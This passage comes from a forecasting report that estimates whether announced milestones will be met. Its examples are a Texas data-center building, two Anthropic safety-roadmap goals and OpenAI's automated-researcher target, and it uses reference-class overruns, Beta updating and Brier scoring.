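If a promise has a 20% chance of being withdrawn each year, it has a 51% chance of lasting three years. A constant rate is too simple, because the temptation to withdraw grows as the time to act on the promise approaches. A forecaster should therefore ask what the developer would have to give up to keep the promise, and who can rewrite it. Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by keeping this promise, and it had reserved the right to revise the policy. These facts would have justified forecasting a high chance of withdrawal, but not a particular date.

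### Internal and public dates

The most direct way to separate optimism from deception is to compare a public promise with what staff privately expected on the same day. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi interviewed people who had worked on large British transport projects. One said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but added that these were hard to pass on because high costs reduced the chance of national funding. This account shows that private and public estimates can differ, but not how often.

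The leaked dates for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and OpenAI's Orion provide some evidence of honest optimism, because they were too early even though nobody had announced them to impress the public. However, missed dates are more likely to leak than dates that were met, and managers may also give one another optimistic dates to win resources.

Thomas says many Anthropic staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, 13 months before its release. In March and May 2025, Anthropic published two revisions that kept the old approach. The discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to change its approach, and thezvi reports that the board approved the change only "very recently" before the announcement. But people who relied on the pause commitment in 2025 would have wanted to know about the discussion.

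Court filings or former employees' records could provide stronger evidence if they showed that when a company announced a date, its engineers expected a later one.

### Remedies for each cause

An uplift works best when an estimate is too low because of honest optimism. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) cites a study that found smaller overruns in Britain after the government introduced reference-class forecasting.

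Uplifts help less with selection. If the customer in the earlier example adds a third to all three estimates, they become 24, 32 and 40 months. The winning estimate is now correct, but the customer still chooses the same developer for no good reason. A separate uplift for each developer, based on that developer's record, could improve the choice.

A dishonest company can cancel out an uplift. If it wants customers to expect a data center in 20 months and knows that they add 30% to every announced duration, it can announce 15 months. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore want promoters to share the cost of their errors. Under British guidance they describe, a local authority would pay at least half of any cost increase within an agreed allowance, and all of any increase beyond it. A developer that owed its tenant money for each month of delay would have a similar reason to give an honest date.

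Penalizing late model releases would be riskier, because a company could avoid the penalty by rushing its safety tests. It would be safer to penalize releasing a model without the promised safeguard.

Even a binding rule can fail if the people it is meant to restrain can get it changed. The law authorizing the Sydney Opera House required parliament to amend it each time the budget rose by 10%, but this didn't prevent the building's famous overrun. Penalties also worsen the problem Karnofsky describes, since a company that must stop when it finds a dangerous ability has less reason to look for one. An outside evaluator should therefore judge whether a model has such an ability. Eliasson reports that outside checks on early cost estimates greatly reduced overruns in Norway.

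Companies still need to be able to drop bad promises. In Sweden, the estimated cost of transport projects rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but the government rarely canceled a project once it was in the national plan. Eliasson thinks this failure to reconsider projects is a more basic problem than the inaccurate estimates. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening its roadmap goals simply because it can't achieve them. Outsiders could check this more easily if the company stated, when it set each goal, what would justify changing it.

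## Worked forecasts for milestones due after December 2026

Each forecast below has fixed rules for what counts as success, because almost any forecast can look right if the forecaster chooses those rules after the deadline. The forecasts were calculated for this report from public information up to early December 2026. By then, no company had announced meeting or withdrawing any of these milestones.

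Every forecast uses the first public date as its baseline, because companies announce dates years ahead and "then quietly shift them", as SynMax puts it. A promise counts as a miss if it is late, narrowed or dropped, or if no outcome has been published by the end of a short grace period. The forecaster should still record which of these happened, and why.

### The first building at Stargate Shackelford

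Vantage Data Centers announced in August 2025 that it had begun construction of its ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, and would deliver the first building in the second half of 2026. The company's site page, *Shackelford County (Frontier)*, still gives that date. But a filing registered with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation on June 29, 2026, lists a completion date of February 15, 2027, the earliest for any of the buildings (*Architectural Barriers Project Details Page*, 2026).

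Adding the six months that Epoch AI allows for installing the computers gives two possible starting points:

- **The 2025 promise.** Land clearing began around August 1, 2025. If Vantage handed over the building on December 31, 2026, it would be working by June 30, 2027, a plan of 698 days.
- **The 2026 filing.** Counting from June 29, 2026, the building would be working by August 15, 2027, a plan of 412 days.

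P50 and P80 dates require a distribution of overruns, but the published figures for most project types give only the mean overrun and the share of projects that were late. We can fill the gap by assuming that delays get rarer exponentially as they get longer, and that every project that wasn't late finished exactly on time:

Overrun for certainty *p* = (*m* / *L*) × ln(*L* / (1 − *p*))

Here *m* is the mean overrun and *L* is the share of projects that finish late. In Foresight's data center figures, the mean overrun is 34% and 90% of projects finish late, so the P50 overrun is (0.34 / 0.9) × ln(0.9 / 0.5), or 22%.

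The formula's estimates are close to the recorded values where we can check them. Using the mean overrun for nuclear plants and the share that finished late, it gives a P50 of 43% and a P80 of 107%. The Swiss repository study recorded 40% and 104%. For dams, the formula gives a median of 25%, compared with a recorded 27%.

| Class | P50 and P80 overruns | P50 and P80 dates from the 2025 promise | P50 and P80 dates from the 2026 filing |
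|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms | 8% and 40% | August 2027 and April 2028 | September 2027 and January 2028 |
| Data centers (Foresight) | 22% and 57% | December 2027 and August 2028 | November 2027 and April 2028 |
| Coal, oil and gas plants | 20% and 63% | November 2027 and September 2028 | November 2027 and May 2028 |

If the forecast starts from the 2025 promise, the choice of reference class moves the P50 date by about three months and the P80 date by about five. Both gaps are smaller if it starts from the filing, because less work remained at that point. It's unclear whether these percentages fit an estimate made halfway through construction. Planners know more by then, but power and equipment, which often cause the delays, are still to come.

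The data center row depends on figures from a vendor, Foresight, that may describe large projects in general. For a 698-day plan, they imply that 64% of data centers open more than three months late, close to the 60% from another vendor, nPlan. The wind farm figures imply 44%, close to SynMax's estimate of 40% for projects due in 2026. The nPlan and SynMax figures therefore differ by about as much as the two reference classes do. An Oxford study by Stephen Lezak and Foresight's co-founder, Atif Ansar, puts the share of planned AI data centers behind schedule at 35% to 50%, according to the university's Smith School. That is far below nine in ten, though projects on schedule now can still finish late.

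The campus will make its own power from gas, so records of off-grid power projects are also relevant. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, by the consultancy Occam Edge, scores 18 of them on how standardized their design, permits and purchasing were. It reports that the most standardized third ran about two months late on average and the least standardized third about ten. Adding those delays to June 30, 2027 gives a range from the end of August 2027 to the end of April 2028. But each third contains only about six projects, and Occam Edge sells a service that tracks this kind of risk.

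Permits look like less of a threat than they were at Project Jupiter. Thomas (2026) reports in Cleanview's newsletter that the power supplier, VoltaGrid, received a permit for 620 gas engines on November 19. Its earlier permit covered 709 MW, already several times what one building needs. The state's governor-elect has promised to pause data center permits after she takes office on January 19, but says she can't stop projects that already have them. Even with a permit, the engines could arrive late.

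**The first building has an estimated 65% chance of working by December 31, 2027.** The three classes give 63%, 76% and 63% when measured from the filing, and 55%, 70% and 56% when measured from the 2025 promise.

The forecast event is at least 70 MW of computers, half of one building's planned capacity, running in any of the ten buildings. Any building counts because the numbering is confusing. The February 2027 filing is for Building 5, while Zabalist's *Vantage DC Abilene*, a copy of another filing, shows that Building 1 isn't due until August 11, 2027.

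Epoch AI is the natural source for resolving this forecast, but only if it has direct evidence, such as a statement to investors or a thermal image. Its current date is an estimate, so if nobody updated the page, it would show the building as operational on August 15, 2027, even if construction were running late.

### Anthropic's two goals for January 1, 2027

Anthropic has two safety goals due on January 1. One is a system that investigates attacks on its products with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some products. The other is to move toward what the company calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all its critical AI development work and AI that searches those records for threats or worrying behavior. Both goals were still open on October 19, with the same due date as in May.

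The Beta distribution is a convenient way to combine a reference class with a short record. It describes our uncertainty about a success rate *r* with two numbers, *a* and *b*:

Density at *r* ∝ *r*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *r*)^(*b* − 1)

Average success rate = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success multiplies the density by *r* and each failure multiplies it by 1 − *r*, so updating adds the number of successes to *a* and the number of failures to *b*.

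Firms achieved 61% of the corporate emissions targets in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Beta(3, 2) has an average of 60%, close enough for a starting point. Anthropic's seven closed goals then change it as follows:

| Count of Anthropic's goals | Updated distribution | Chance of meeting the next goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: five of seven met | Beta(8, 4) | 67% |
| Strict: three of seven met | Beta(6, 6) | 50% |
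| Technical goals only: two of four met | Beta(5, 4) | 56% |

The last row excludes the three goals that required only a decision or a document. Anthropic met all three on the lenient count, but that is weak evidence that it can build a monitoring system. Of the technical goals, it met automated red-teaming and the output-verification prototype but fell short on the secure environment and the constitution goal.

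Beta(3, 2) gives the emissions record the same weight as five of Anthropic's own goals. We have no statistical basis for choosing five. The study covered 1,041 firms, so we know the rate for emissions targets quite precisely, but we don't know how closely an AI company's safety goals resemble them. If each firm counted as much as one of Anthropic's goals, five successes out of seven would leave the estimate at 61%. If the whole study counted as much as one goal, the estimate would rise to 70% on the lenient count and fall to 45% on the strict one. A forecaster should choose the weight before seeing the resulting estimate.

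**The forecast is a 55% chance for each goal**, which is close to the technical count. The wording of the monitoring goal makes success easier to claim, since a company can move toward a state without reaching it. But in early October Anthropic finished its third goal with the same deadline, so the remaining two may be harder.

The chance of meeting both goals is slightly higher than multiplying the separate chances would suggest, because a success on one is evidence that Anthropic is good at meeting such goals:

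Chance of both = *a*(*a* + 1) / ((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1))

For Beta(5, 4) this gives 33%, with a 44% chance that Anthropic meets exactly one and a 22% chance that it meets neither.

The event occurs if Anthropic reports by January 31, 2027, in its roadmap or its archive of closed goals, that it finished the work by January 1. Anthropic took 18 days to publish the result of the constitution goal, so a month's grace seems fair. Only Anthropic can see the systems, so it has to judge whether they work, but anyone can compare its report with the wording of the goal. An investigation system limited to some products would still count, because the goal allows that. A system that needs a person to run most investigations would narrow the goal, as would monitoring that leaves out a major part of model development.

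Anthropic also has two policy goals due around then, a proposal on outside evaluators by December 15, 2026 and one on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. It can meet the January goal by publishing its reasons for deciding not to make a proposal. Adding such goals to the record would raise the apparent success rate but provide little evidence of whether the company can build safeguards on time.

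### OpenAI's automated AI researcher

In September 2026 OpenAI was still aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The three kinds of evidence on whether it will succeed support very different conclusions.

**Past projects suggest that OpenAI will reach this goal late.** OpenAI announced the goal in October 2025, about 29 months before the deadline. The 24% average delay for public-sector IT projects would move the date to October 2028, and NASA's median schedule overrun of 35% would move it to about the end of January 2029. Only one in ten of the NASA missions finished on time, so by that record OpenAI has a 10% chance of meeting its deadline.

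**OpenAI's own record suggests that it will be on time.** The company says it met its earlier goal of building an automated research intern. Adding that success to the same Beta(3, 2) starting point gives Beta(4, 2), or a 67% chance of being on time. However, the intern was an easier goal, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had been met.

**Forecasts of AI's abilities fall in between.** In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That was about 32 months away, and OpenAI's target of March 2028 was about 23. If the chance is the same each month, 60% by the end of 2028 means 1 − 0.4^(23/32), or 48%, by March 2028. The monthly chance probably rises as models improve, which would make 48% too high. Clark's forecast also covered any company,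 not just OpenAI. On the other hand, OpenAI's goal is probably easier than fully training a successor, since its system would work under human supervision.

Recent progress partly supports Clark's view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can reproduce published research from its code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR also found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. But a project that takes a researcher a month is about ten times as long, and someone also has to decide which project is worth doing.

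The average of 10%, 67% and 48% is 42%. Equal weights are arbitrary, but there is no good way to choose better ones.

**The forecast is a 50% chance that OpenAI credibly reports meeting the goal by March 31, 2028, with a reasonable range of 35% to 65%.** This is above the average because OpenAI can decide what counts as an automated researcher. A reader who trusts the NASA record more, or expects OpenAI to pause development for safety, might choose a number near 35%, while one who expects AI to speed up the remaining research might choose one near 65%. There is perhaps a 25% chance that an outside evaluator with access to the system also agrees by September 30, 2028, because an evaluator might use a stricter definition or never get the chance to check.

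The 50% forecast is that OpenAI will say by April 30, 2028 that it met the goal on time, and will publish evidence of a system carrying out whole research projects. Readers can judge that evidence against the goal Sam Altman announced in 2025. If people still plan each project and the system does only parts of it, the goal has been narrowed and counts as missed. A safety pause also counts as a miss, with the reason noted. Success by another company doesn't count.

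### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Some sites add up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.)

| Forecast | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
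|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford's first building working by the end of 2027 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Automated attack investigations | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Monitoring of AI development | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Automated researcher, by OpenAI's account | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Automated researcher, confirmed by an outside evaluator | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*. For example, if the true chance is 55%, a forecast of 55% has an expected score of about 0.25, while a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.37.

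Readers can score a P80 date the same way, as an 80% forecast. They can also compare these forecasts with a baseline of believing the companies, which gives every promise a 100% chance and so scores 0 for each one kept and 1 for each one missed. On the two Anthropic goals, this baseline would score better than the forecasts if the company meets both and worse if it misses either. Five results are too few to show which approach is better in general, especially because both Anthropic goals depend on one company's priorities and both OpenAI forecasts depend on one system.
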